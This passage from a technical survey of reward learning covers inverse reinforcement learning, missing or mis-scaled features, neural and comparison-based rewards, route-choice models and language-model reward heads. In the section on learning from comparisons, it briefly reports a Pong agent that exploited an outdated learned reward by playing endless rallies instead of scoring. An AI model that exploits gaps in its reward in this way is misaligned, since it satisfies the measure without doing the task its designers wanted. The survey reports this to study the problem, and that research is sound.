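An irrelevant feature on its own lowered the score only slightly. The add-only method could not remove the fridge feature and still scored 0.95, probably because the learner can give an irrelevant feature a weight near zero when the demonstrations vary enough. The narrow feature lowered scores far more. A learner with a feature for the stove but not for heat sources in general has no basis for avoiding the kettle, and neither of the limited methods scored above 0.70.

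The table gives less evidence about missing features. The add-only method could add the stove and the remove-only method started with it, so neither shows the effect of leaving it out. Another method asked the language model to rewrite the whole list in one step, and it scored 0.64 when only the stove was missing. That score may roughly indicate the effect of a missing feature, although the rewrite could also have damaged other entries.

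The scores also mix the effect of a bad list with each method's own mistakes. When the stove was missing and the fridge was surplus, the add-only method should have ended up with the goal, the stove and the fridge. It had the same list in the surplus-only case, but it scored 0.59 in one case and 0.95 in the other, so the list alone doesn't explain the gap.

In a second test, a simulated seven-jointed arm carried coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball and received five corrections in a row. FLEX kept its high score, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. The researchers had designed the sequence to require every type of edit, which favours a method that can make all of them. Twelve people then tried three of the methods in simulation and rated FLEX significantly higher than the other two at understanding what they meant. However, they were correcting the robot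 towards a preference the researchers had set, not one of their own.

### Features on the wrong scale

Abbeel and Ng's method stops when the learned policy's feature totals lie within a fixed distance of the expert's. This distance combines unlike quantities, such as tilt and path length, so it depends on the units chosen for each. With a tolerance of 0.05, an engineer who records tilt in full turns accepts a difference of up to 18 degrees in total tilt. If she records it in degrees, the method accepts a difference of at most 0.05 degrees. Abbeel and Ng require every feature to lie between 0 and 1, but tilt in full turns meets that condition, and a tenth of a turn may be enough to spill the coffee.

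Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, argued that close feature totals guarantee close returns only when the designer's feature scales match the true ones. Their example has two features with equal true weights of about 0.71. The expert's totals are 0 and 1, and the learner's are −0.05 and 1, a distance of 0.05. The expert's return is 0.71 and the learner's is 0.67, or 95 per cent of the expert's. If the user's reward instead depends on the first feature at 100 times the recorded scale, the learner's first total becomes −5 and its return drops to −2.83. The expert's return is unchanged because the expert's total for that feature is zero. The learner's return falls without limit as the mismatch in scale grows, although the recorded totals are still 0.05 apart.

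The inequality behind the guarantee still holds in this example. It limits the loss to the tolerance times the length of the weight vector. Abbeel and Ng assumed that this length was at most 1, but here it is about 71, so the limit is 3.5, exactly what the learner loses. The designer could compensate by making the tolerance 71 times tighter, but she would have to know in advance that the scale was wrong.

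Neu and Szepesvári proposed a different method that adjusts the reward weights until the resulting policy chooses the same actions as the expert. One version uses natural gradients, a way of choosing each adjustment so that the result doesn't depend on how the designer expressed the weights. They tested the method on ten-by-ten grids with five random features and ten expert demonstrations of 100 steps each. They measured error as the squared difference between the learned and the expert's action probabilities, counting states the expert visits often more heavily.

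With the original features, the average error was 0.005 for natural gradients and 0.047 for Abbeel and Ng's method. The researchers then mixed and rescaled the features with a random matrix. The true reward was still a weighted sum of the new features, so an ideal learner would do no worse. The error fell to zero for natural gradients but rose to 0.070 for Abbeel and Ng's method. When the researchers added random noise of up to half of each feature's maximum value, the features no longer expressed the true reward exactly, and the errors were 0.016 for natural gradients and 0.247 for Abbeel and Ng's method.

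The effect of rescaling on Abbeel and Ng's method is less certain than these averages suggest, because its error with the original features varied widely between runs. The measure used in the comparison also favors the newer method. Abbeel and Ng aimed to match the expert's return, which a policy can do while choosing different actions. Even so, a fivefold increase in error from noisy features is a poor result, because the method's features will never be exact in practice.

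### Low apparent rationality as a warning

In all of these cases, the learner looks for the best weights for the features it has but does not check whether any weights fit the data well. Bobu and colleagues proposed a check based on β, the number in the noisily rational model that measures how reliably a person picks the better option. Most methods fix β in advance, but theirs estimates it together with the weights. Doubling every weight has the same effect on the model's predictions as doubling β, so they keep the weight vector at length 1, which makes the values of β comparable.

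If the person cares about something on the list, some set of weights will make her look nearly rational, and β will be high for those weights. If she cares about something else, her behaviour will look random under every set of weights, and β will be low for all of them, which is the sign of a missing feature.

In one illustration, a robot's feature list contained efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. A perfect simulated demonstration of staying close to the table led to the right weights and the highest β. A real person's demonstration of the same behavior also led to the right weights, but with a lower β. After a simulated demonstration of keeping a cup away from a person's body, a feature missing from the list, the learner's belief spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

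The learner needs to estimate β quickly from physical corrections, so Bobu and colleagues compare the effort of the person's push with the least effort that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. Suppose a push of 2 units straight down would have lowered the cup by the observed amount. If the person pushed with 2.2 units, the push was an efficient way to lower the cup. If they pushed with 10 units, mostly sideways, they were probably trying to do something else. The estimate of β depends on the difference between the squared efforts and is more than 100 times lower for the 10-unit push.

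A robot can respond to a low β by stopping to ask, ignoring the correction, or learning less from it. When β is zero, the model gives the observed behaviour the same probability under all weights, so Bayes' rule leaves the robot's beliefs unchanged. In the upright mug example, this greatly reduced the false learning about the table. It did not teach the robot to keep the mug upright, because a low β does not identify the missing feature.

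But careless people also produce a low β. Suppose a robot knows only about path length and assumes that shorter is better. One user takes the detour ten times out of ten to protect her laptop. Another has no preference and takes it five times. The best estimate of β is zero for both, although the first user is perfectly consistent. Only the pattern of repeated choices distinguishes them. If the two routes were equally likely, five detours in ten would happen about one time in four, and ten in ten about one time in a thousand.

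A longer feature list can make a missing feature harder to notice. If the list also includes tilt, and the first user always keeps the cup level, then a large weight on tilt explains part of what she does. The estimate of β rises, and the unexplained detours no longer trigger a warning. If the engineer also allows positive weights on length, the learner can wrongly explain the detours as a preference for longer paths. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect that a robot with a more expressive set of possible rewards will need much more human input to reveal that none of them explains all of it.

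### Asking about a neglected feature

Demonstrations can also fail to teach a feature that is on the list. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a person who concentrates on keeping a cup upright and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have had too much to think about. The paper gives each feature its own β, and when a feature's β is near zero, demonstrations provide almost no information about its weight.

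One method measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations. People tend to hold steady the things they are attending to, so large variation suggests neglect. What counts as large depends on the feature, so the method compares the demonstrations with simulated ones in which the demonstrator did or did not attend to that feature. A language model screens out features that few people would care about. The robot then says which feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations. The method can't find a feature that nobody listed, because it has no values for that feature to compare.

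In simulation, a robot arm carried coffee past a laptop and a person. The simulated user gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of four relevant features, then up to five more focused on whatever the robot asked about. The robot generally recovered the true reward faster when it asked about features with suspicious variation than when it asked about random ones. The gain was small when the neglected feature was height above the table, because paths that did well on the other three features often did well on that one too.

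Merker and colleagues then ran a study in which twelve people each taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot either simply asked for demonstrations, first showed the path it would take, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The named feature was always the correct one, so the study did not test the detection step. The researchers added the new demonstrations to a fixed earlier set and measured the change in the quality of the learned reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Naming the feature improved it by 0.021 on average, while the other two conditions made it worse by 0.018 and 0.016.

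The difference was statistically significant, but most of it came from how the learner used the data. The learner was given the feature each new demonstration was about only in the third condition, so it gave that feature extra weight and discounted the others only in that condition. Without this adjustment, the named-feature demonstrations also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When the learner made the adjustment in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183).

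Participants followed the request. They mostly reported concentrating on the named feature, and their handling of the other features became less consistent. But they interpreted the request differently. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people brought the arm closer than before to show a safe working distance, while others moved it as far away as they could.

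## Letting the learner build the features

Suppose the user of the coffee robot minds the mug passing over her laptop only when the mug is full. An engineer gives the learner two yes-or-no features, "near" for a path that passes over the laptop and "full" for a mug with coffee in it. The learner fits the reward w₁·near + w₂·full. Say that a full mug over the laptop lowers the user's reward by 2.2 points and that she has no preference among the other three cases.

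| Path | Mug | near | full | near × full | User's reward | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the laptop | Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Over the laptop | Empty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | w₁ |
| Around the laptop | Full | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | w₂ |
| Over the laptop | Full | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2.2 | w₁ + w₂ |

The empty mug over the laptop requires w₁ to be zero, and the full mug on the detour requires w₂ to be zero. The full mug over the laptop then also scores zero instead of −2.2. A weighted sum applies the same penalty for "near" whether the mug is full or empty, so no choice of weights can express this preference.

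A learner that tries anyway gets both kinds of trip wrong. Under the noisily rational model with β at 1, the user takes the detour 90 per cent of the time with a full mug and 50 per cent of the time with an empty one. If half her trips are with a full mug, she passes over the laptop on 30 per cent of all trips. A maximum entropy learner matches that rate by setting w₁ to about −0.85, and it then predicts 30 per cent for full and empty mugs alike. It would send a full mug over the laptop three times as often as she does. The weight on "full" never moves, because a full mug adds the same amount to both routes. The learner's feature totals match the user's, so the error doesn't show up in its training objective.

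The fix is to add a third feature, near × full, which equals 1 only for a full mug over the laptop. With a weight of −2.2 on the product and zero on the other two features, the reward fits all four cases. The reward is still a weighted sum, so the methods for fitting linear rewards still work. However, somebody has to think of the product. Ten base features have 45 possible pairs and 120 possible triples, and an engineer can't easily tell in advance which matter.

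### Searching for combinations

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) automated the search for features in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, FIRL, starts from a list of simple features and joins them into logical conjunctions, such as "driving fast and close to a police car". They tested it on a simulated highway with two expert drivers. The lawful driver did not speed in the right lane, and the outlaw driver did not speed near police cars, so each preference depended on a combination of features. The feature list also contained many irrelevant entries.

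The lawful driver's average speed was 2.41 on the simulator's scale, and FIRL's was 2.31. Abbeel and Ng's method and a maximum margin method, both limited to weighted sums of the supplied features, averaged 1.05 and 1.07, about the same as a random policy. The gap in predicting actions was smaller, with FIRL wrong 22.9 per cent of the time, the maximum margin method 27.0 per cent and Abbeel and Ng's method 38.6 per cent.

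A third competitor also built new features, by training classifiers on the supplied ones, but so many of those were irrelevant that it did no better than plain maximum margin. When Levine and colleagues started it with a single relevant speed feature, its average speed matched the lawful driver's to three digits, yet it sometimes sped in the right lane. The matching average again hid a mistake about when speeding was acceptable.

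Conjunctions are either true or false, so a reward built from them changes in steps. Levine, Koltun and Popović, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used a smoother model. The learner chooses reward values for a set of reference situations, usually ones that occur in the demonstrations. The reward of any other situation is a blend of these values, in which similar situations count for more. The similarity of two situations x and x′ is

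k(x, x′) = c · exp(−½ Σ aₖ(xₖ − x′ₖ)²)

where xₖ is the value of feature k, aₖ is a relevance weight for that feature, and c sets the overall scale. The learner adjusts the reference rewards and the relevance weights together. It looks for values that make the demonstrations probable, with a penalty for complicated functions.

If the relevance weight for the mug's colour falls to zero, a red mug and a blue mug count as the same situation. If the weights for "near" and "full" are both 4, a full mug over the laptop has a similarity of 0.14c to an empty mug in the same place, so the two can have very different rewards without anyone specifying the product of "near" and "full". On a driving task with human demonstrations, the learned reward correctly penalised speeding near police. Neither linear maximum entropy IRL nor FIRL captured this penalty accurately. The designer still supplied the distances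 to the nearest car of each type in front, behind and to the sides.

Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, went back to writing the reward as a weighted sum of features, but generated the candidate features by formula. The candidates are the state variables, their squares and their pairwise products, so four state variables give 14 candidates. Matching the expert's totals on all of them means matching the mean of every state variable and how the variables vary together.

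The method then discards most of the candidates. Under the maximum entropy model, the logarithm of a path's probability is a weighted sum of its feature totals plus a constant, so a useful feature should help predict that logarithm. The researchers estimated each path's probability from how often the demonstrations visit similar states. They ranked the candidates by how well each one predicts this estimate on its own, and kept the best. The estimate treats the states on a path as independent, which is a crude assumption because each state leads to the next.

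They tested the method on three standard simulated control tasks and scored the resulting policies by the tasks' true rewards, averaged over ten runs.

| Features in the reward | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Two-link arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| All quadratic candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Hand-picked | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| Automatically selected | −217 | 455 | −135 |
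| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

Hand-picked features did about as well as automatically selected ones on the pendulum but failed on the other two tasks, even though the researchers had refined their choices by trial and error. On the cart and pole, using all the candidate features worked much worse than selecting among them, possibly because some correlated with the expert's behaviour by chance.

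The state variables in these tasks were already compact descriptions such as angles and speeds. On the coffee task, the candidates would include near × full if the state contained both "near" and "full". If the state contained the coordinates of the hand and the laptop instead of "near", a sum of squares and products could express their squared distance. But multiplying that distance by "full" requires products of three variables, which the list leaves out. Whether the learner can find the preference therefore still depends on the state variables and polynomial degree the designer chooses.

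### Replacing the weighted sum with a network

A neural network can learn combinations of its input features during training. For example, a single hidden unit that computes max(0, near + full − 1) outputs 1 for a full mug over the laptop and 0 in the other three cases. This equals the missing product, near × full, so a readout weight of −2.2 completes the reward. An engineer could set these numbers by hand, but training can also find them because the numbers inside the unit are parameters, like the readout weight.

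Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to train such a network on demonstrations. The loss is the negative logarithm of the demonstrations' probability, plus a penalty on large weights. Leaving out the penalty, it is

loss = log Z − (average total reward of the demonstrated paths)

where Z is the sum of exp(total reward) over all possible paths. Suppose the reward of one state s rises slightly. By the same reasoning as for a weight in the linear method, the log-probability of the demonstrations changes at the rate

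v_demo(s) − v_model(s)

the difference between the demonstrated and the expected number of visits. The chain rule then gives the gradient for the parameters θ:

Σₛ (v_demo(s) − v_model(s)) · ∂r(s)/∂θ

For a weighted sum, ∂r(s)/∂θ is φ(s), and the gradient becomes demonstrated feature counts minus expected feature counts. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents this linear form. For a network, backpropagation computes ∂r(s)/∂θ. Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that the linear method is the special case of a network with one output connected directly to the inputs.

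On the coffee task, a learner that starts with all rewards at zero expects each of the four cases on a quarter of trips. The user carries a full mug over the laptop on 5 per cent of trips and around it on 45 per cent, so the differences between the user's frequencies and the learner's are −0.20 and +0.20. For the empty mug, both differences are zero. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the learner adds up the differences for each feature. The total for "near" is −0.20, so its weight falls, which also lowers the reward of carrying an empty mug over the laptop. The total for "full" is zero, so its weight doesn't change. A network with a suitable hidden unit can lower the reward of only the case that the user avoids.

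Wulfmeier's group tested this on a grid in which every cell was randomly red or blue. Each cell had nine features, which gave the colours in the three-by-three block around it. The reward was positive if exactly four of the nine were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. A weighted sum of these features cannot represent this reward, and a method that builds conjunctions would need 512 of them, one for every pattern of colours. The network learned the reward accurately from 128 demonstrations. The Gaussian-process method struggled because it relies on similar situations having similar rewards, and here changing the colour of a single cell can turn a positive reward negative.

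The Gaussian process needed fewer demonstrations than the network on an easier grid with smoother rewards. The network needed more demonstrations when the researchers replaced the prepared features with the raw map and added filters that combine neighbouring cells. With enough demonstrations, it performed almost as well as it had with the prepared features. Those features were designed to be ideal for the task, so learned ones could at best equal them.

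The designer no longer has to list combinations, or even spatial features if the world is a grid. Wulfmeier's method still needs a model of how actions change the world, and it solves the whole planning problem again after every update.

### Estimating the normalising term by sampling

A real robot arm rarely comes with such a model, and its possible paths form a continuum that no program can sum over. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated Z from samples instead. They worked with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Written with rewards, their loss is

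loss = log[(1/M) Σⱼ exp(r(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)] − (1/N) Σᵢ r(τᵢ)

The τᵢ are the N demonstrated paths, the τⱼ are M sampled paths, and q(τⱼ) is the probability that the sampler produces τⱼ. Dividing by q corrects for the sampler producing some paths more often than others, since a path produced twice as often counts half as much each time.

The quality of the estimate depends heavily on the sampler. With a full mug, the detour has a reward of 0 and the straight path −2.2, so Z is 1 + exp(−2.2), or about 1.11. Suppose the sampler takes the detour only once in a hundred tries. The average is right in the long run, but more than a third of batches of 100 samples contain no detour, and those batches give an estimate of 0.11. Suppose instead the sampler takes the detour nine times in ten, as the user does. A detour then contributes 1/0.9 and a straight path 0.11/0.1. Both are about 1.11, so any single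 sample gives the right answer.

The best sampler is therefore a policy that already behaves as the current reward predicts. Nobody has such a policy at the start, so Finn and colleagues trained one alongside the reward. In each round, the robot runs the current policy, the learner updates the reward using every path collected so far, and reinforcement learning improves the policy on the new reward. They also had to add the demonstrations to the samples. Otherwise, the learner could keep raising the reward of the demonstrated paths without raising its estimate of Z, and the loss often fell without limit.

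The researchers tested the method on a two-armed robot, using 25 to 30 demonstrations per task in which a person guided the arm by hand. One task was to place a dish gently in a rack. When the researchers wrote the cost function themselves, the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate. With the learned cost, the robot succeeded in every trial, while it succeeded in none with an earlier method that sampled from a fixed distribution.

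The other task was to pour almonds from one cup into another. It has the same structure as the example of the full mug near the laptop, because the robot should tilt the cup only when it is over the target. The robot succeeded in 84.7 per cent of trials with a neural cost, and in none with a simpler cost that squares weighted sums of the raw inputs.

The researchers still had to make many design choices. In the dish task, the input to the cost was the gripper's position relative to the target, which is close to a hand-made feature. They added penalties for costs that change abruptly along a path and for demonstrations that do not make steady progress towards the goal. For the almond task, they used visual features that a separate network had learned from camera images. They also tried to learn costs directly from pixels, but the demonstrations did not constrain the costs enough.

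The learned reward also transferred less well than the policy. When the researchers moved the almond cup, kept the learned cost fixed and trained a new policy on it, success fell to 34 per cent. The 84.7 per cent came from continuing to learn the cost while the robot practised with the cup in its new place. The cost seems to have been accurate mainly around the paths the robot had sampled.

### Learning from comparisons

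Pairwise comparisons avoid the normalising problem, because with two clips the sum in the noisily rational formula has only two terms. Christiano and colleagues used this to train neural rewards. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total predicted rewards of the two clips, and let P be the probability that the formula, with β at 1, gives to the person preferring clip 1. The loss for one comparison is

loss = −y·log P − (1 − y)·log(1 − P)

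where y is 1 if she preferred clip 1, 0 if she preferred clip 2, and ½ if she called it a tie. With a predicted lead of 2.2 points for clip 1, the loss is 0.11 if she agrees and 2.3 if she disagrees. To reduce it, the learner changes the parameters in the direction

(y − P) · (∂R₁/∂θ − ∂R₂/∂θ)

This resembles the gradient for demonstrations. The learner compares what the person did with what the model predicted, and backpropagation uses the difference to compute how each parameter should change.

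Earlier comparison-based methods assumed a reward linear in hand-coded features and worked on small problems, some with four degrees of freedom. Christiano's group trained rewards for simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and for Atari games. For the Atari games they used no hand-engineered features, and the network took the last four screen images as input. The designer therefore did not have to supply a feature list, a demonstration, or a model of the world.

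The evidence is stronger for some tasks than for others. On the simulated robots, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward. But those true rewards were simple functions of distances, positions and velocities, which an engineer could have listed. The Atari games were a harder test, and the results were mixed. The agent matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but with human raters it never got past the first level of Q*bert. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips. It is unclear how anyone would write a reward for backflips, so they could judge the result only by watching it.

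Designers can also pass on information without writing a feature. The standard robot tasks end an episode when the robot falls over, so the learner can infer that falling is bad. Christiano's group removed these endings for that reason. On one task, they told the raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and the raters' comparisons worked considerably better than automatic ones based on the true reward. The researchers had put their own idea of what mattered into the reward through the instructions.

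As with guided cost learning, the reward had to be learned while the policy changed. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the agent later reached situations that the raters had never judged. On Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played endless identical rallies.

### Neural rewards on real roads

Route choice allows a fairer comparison of the designs because, as the Pittsburgh taxi study found, weighted sums of road properties already work well there. In *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling with context-dependent rewards*, Zhao and Liang (2022) used GPS traces from Shanghai taxis over six days in April 2015. They kept 24,470 trips of at least 15 road segments each, in an area with 712 segments.

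Their method trains two networks against each other. A policy network generates routes, and a reward network learns to tell the drivers' turns from the generated ones. The policy network then uses the reward network's scores to make its routes more realistic. As in guided cost learning, the learned policy replaces an exact calculation of Z.

The method predicted routes significantly better than the established models (p < 0.001), including a linear one closely related to maximum entropy IRL. It also outperformed them on destinations absent from the training data. The improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the network, however, because the new method also had different inputs. Its reward depended directly on the trip's destination, whereas the linear model gave each move the same immediate reward wherever the driver was going. In a separate pair of models, which choose among the five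 shortest paths, replacing the weighted sum with a network made little difference, though the fixed choice of five paths may have limited both.

The Shanghai model still used engineered inputs, and they were essential. Its networks received the length and type of each road segment, the direction of each turn, and several facts about the shortest path to the destination, including its length and number of turns. Zhao and Liang measured error as the number of edits needed to turn the predicted route into the real one, divided by the real route's length. When they removed the facts about the destination, the error rose from 0.23 to 0.83, and many predicted routes went in circles without arriving.

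One learned feature did reduce the error, from 0.245 to 0.223. It was a short list of numbers describing each driver, which the network learned for the 50 drivers with the most trips.

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, worked with a road network of 200 million states and 110 million training trips. To keep the computation manageable, their algorithm treats the driver as noisily rational for only the next few road segments and assumes the best route after that. Every reward started from a hand-tuned baseline, the predicted travel time plus penalties for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The inputs were also engineered: travel time, distance, surface, speed limit, road type and changes of street name.

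The table shows how often each reward predicted the whole route exactly in nine metropolitan areas. The last four rows use the new algorithm.

| Reward | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Weighted sum of road properties | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network on road properties | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| One weight per road segment | 49.3% | 54.1% |
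| Neural network and one weight per segment | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The headline gains of 15.9 per cent for driving and 24.1 per cent for two-wheelers are relative improvements over the hand-tuned penalties. The neural network alone gained less than one percentage point over a learned weighted sum, while giving every road segment its own weight gained about four. A reward with per-segment weights is itself a weighted sum, with one yes-or-no feature for each segment, and it extends the idea that *Navigate Like a Cabbie* tried in Pittsburgh. The worldwide version has 360 million parameters, compared with 144,000 for the neural network and 3,900 for the learned weighted sum.

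The extra weights helped because they held information that the road properties lacked. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, so the baseline sent drivers on a long detour. The learner corrected the mistake by giving that segment a large positive reward. A network given only the road's listed properties could not have made this correction without also rewarding other roads with the same properties.

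The neural network had only two hidden layers of 18 units and received no raw data such as satellite images, so the study did not test what a larger network could learn from richer inputs. Barnes and colleagues decided against training in one region and using the reward worldwide, which would have taken less computation, partly because a weight learned for one road segment cannot be applied to any other.

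## Learned features with a simple reward fitted on top

A learner can build its feature map φ and its readout g at different times and from different data. A network can learn to describe situations from text, video and simulated practice, which are plentiful but contain no judgments about what the user wants. The learner can then fit a small readout to the few demonstrations or comparisons a person has time to give. Finn's almond-pouring robot worked partly this way, since a separate network had learned its visual features from camera images. Chatbot developers now use a version of this design on a much larger scale.

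### A score from a language model

A language model predicts the next word of a text. Its layers turn the text so far into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and an output head turns the hidden state into a probability for each possible next word. To make a reward model, developers usually remove this head and put a single linear layer in its place, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. *CRISP* (2026) writes the score of a reply y to a prompt x as

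r(x, y) = w·h_last + b

where h_last is the hidden state at the end of the reply, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The developers of *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) put such a layer on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model, and trained it on pairs of replies that people had compared. The loss is the one Christiano's group used for video clips. Because it depends only on the difference between two scores, b cancels out.

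This reward has the same form as Abbeel and Ng's w·φ(s), with h_last as the feature map. However, the model learned these features because they helped it predict text, and no engineer chose them. A model with two billion parameters may have 2,048 features, none with a name, so nobody can look through w for a missing penalty as an engineer could with the taxi weights.

If the pretrained layers are frozen (their parameters stay fixed), training changes only w. Suppose the hidden states are (2, 1) for reply A and (1, 3) for reply B. If w starts at zero, the model gives each reply a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. The rater prefers A. With a step size of 1, the learner adds (y − P)·(h_A − h_B) = 0.5 × (1, −2) to w. Now w is (0.5, −1), A scores 0, B scores −2.5, and the model gives A a 92 per cent chance. The loss is convex in w, and the learner can compute each hidden state once and store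 it.

Frozen hidden states carry some information about preferences. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), a linear layer on a frozen model picked the preferred reply in about 61 per cent of 8,000 held-out pairs from HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons between chatbot replies. Guessing would score 50 per cent. *OR Else* (2026) reports 60 to 61 per cent for a small nonlinear head with about a million parameters on a frozen Llama-3.2-1B, measured on the 8,000 pairs used to train the head. A head of that size could fit 8,000 pairs better, so something other than its size must have limited it, such as the features, the short training run or inconsistent raters.

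Even a weak signal can be useful. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trains linear layers on a small number of labelled comparisons, then uses those layers to label more data for fine-tuning.

### What changes when the whole network trains

Many developers also train the pretrained layers. *CRISP*, for example, initialized the head randomly and then trained it together with every layer beneath it.

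Each comparison now changes the hidden states too. To make the rater's choice more probable, h_A should move in the direction (y − P)·w and h_B in the opposite direction. In the example, seeing the same pair again would push A's hidden state by 0.08 × (0.5, −1) and B's by the same amount in the opposite direction. Backpropagation turns these pushes into weight changes in every layer. Over many comparisons, the network learns to place the replies people prefer further along w.

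The reward is still linear in h_last, but this no longer limits what it can express, because the learner can reshape h_last to suit the comparisons. The result is end-to-end reward learning that starts from a network already trained on text. The loss is no longer convex, and the learner can no longer reuse stored hidden states. Developers often keep the training short. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that one pass through the data worked better than longer training. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) stops after two passes to reduce the risk of brittle rewards. It trains its linear head together with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters that adjusts the pretrained ones.

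The fine-tuning method, as well as the choice of comparisons, affects how much useful information a network's hidden states contain. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested this on Llama reward models that had each learned from a weaker model's labels by one of three methods. It froze the tuned models, fitted a new linear layer to each using reliable labels, and tested that layer on the original data and two unseen datasets. Layers fitted to models tuned with the best method, ANCHOR, were more accurate than those fitted to models tuned with the simplest method, by 4.1 points on the original data and by 4.9 and 0.9 points on the other two datasets.

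### Features learned from earlier tasks

A robot has no equivalent of web text, but it can practise in simulation. *Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) used this practice to learn features for IRL. Its method, BASIS, takes a simulator with several tasks whose rewards are known, along with demonstrations of a new task whose reward is unknown. It outputs a reward for the new task and a policy optimised for that reward.

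1. An agent practises all the known tasks. A network learns one feature map φ for all of them and a separate weight list w for each, so that φ·w predicts the reward the simulator gives.
2. A second network learns the successor features ψ(s, a), the discounted totals of φ that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. These are Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations, counted from a particular action onwards. The expected return of that action is therefore ψ(s, a)·w.
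3. When the demonstrations arrive, the learner keeps φ fixed and starts a new weight list at the average of the old ones. It adjusts w and ψ to make the demonstrated actions probable under the noisily rational formula, with ψ·w as the value of each action. A further loss keeps ψ consistent with φ.

In one test, an agent gathers coloured fruit. Suppose the features count red, orange and green fruit. Going left leads to a discounted total of three red fruit, and going right leads to one red and four orange. With weights of 0.8 for red and 0.2 for orange, left is worth 2.4 and right 1.6, so the model gives a 69 per cent probability that the demonstrator goes left. With the weights swapped, that falls to 6 per cent. The learner can infer a lot about w from a few such choices, without solving a new planning problem for every candidate reward.

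In the practice tasks, the agent picked one type of fruit at a time. The demonstrator preferred red 80 per cent of the time and orange 20 per cent, a mixture the agent had never practised. If φ·w_red and φ·w_orange give the two practice rewards exactly, then φ·(0.8w_red + 0.2w_orange) also gives the reward for the mixture exactly. The learned features can therefore represent any weighted combination of the practice rewards, but not necessarily a preference such as "no red fruit when a green one is near".

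Abdulhai and colleagues also tested simulated driving on a highway and a roundabout, with new combinations of speed, following distance and lane. In all three settings, BASIS came closer to the expert's return than the best competing method, with less than a third as many demonstrations. In fruit picking, its reward predictions were more accurate after 100 demonstrations than the other methods' were after 1,000. But even after 10,000 demonstrations, its policy fell 15 points short of the expert's final reward of 40.

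Practice explains only part of the improvement. A version with successor features but no practice matched or beat the three competing methods on fruit picking and the highway, and did poorly only on the roundabout. Updating φ during the demonstrations made little difference in the highway task. This is weak evidence for freezing features in general, because the new task came from the same family as the practice tasks. The researchers acknowledge that someone has to design practice tasks relevant to the demonstrations, so the designer specifies tasks instead of features.

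### A distribution over the weights

The language-model head and BASIS each produce a single best estimate of w. A small readout also makes it practical to keep every plausible w, weighted by how well it explains the data. Standard Bayesian IRL has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward, which can take hours for a video game. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian REX, which avoids this planning step.

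The method starts from recorded demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A network first learns to compress the screen images into 64 numbers, φ. It trains on the ranked pairs and on side tasks that need no ranking, such as predicting which action came between two images or how far apart in time they are. The method then freezes the network and adds up φ over each demonstration to get a total, Φ. The probability that one demonstration ranks above another depends only on w·Φ for the two, where w is the vector of reward weights.

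The method then samples weights by a random walk. It proposes a small change to w and accepts it if the new weights make the rankings more probable. If they make the rankings less probable, it accepts the change with a chance equal to the ratio of the new probability to the old, so a proposal that halves the probability is accepted half the time. The weights visited approximate the Bayesian distribution over w. With 12 demonstrations and 64 features, scoring each proposal takes only 768 multiplications. The researchers drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, whereas they estimate that standard Bayesian IRL would take more than ten hours on a graphics processor to draw one.

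Bayesian REX was tested on five Atari games with 12 demonstrations each. A policy trained on the average of its sampled rewards beat the best demonstration in every game. On Breakout, the policy scored 391, while the best demonstration scored 32. In three of the five games, Bayesian REX also beat T-REX, which trains a whole network on the same rankings. The two methods scaled the reward differently before training the policy, so the frozen features may not explain the difference. The rankings came from the true game scores of partly trained agents, not from human judgments.

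Features learned without rankings often failed. When the network trained only on the side tasks, the resulting policies scored zero on the racing game Enduro and less than 200 on Beam Rider, where the full method scored more than 5,000. Predicting actions and images apparently did not teach the network everything that affected the score. On Space Invaders, though, training φ on the rankings alone worked better than combining them with the side tasks, so the best mix seems to depend on the game.

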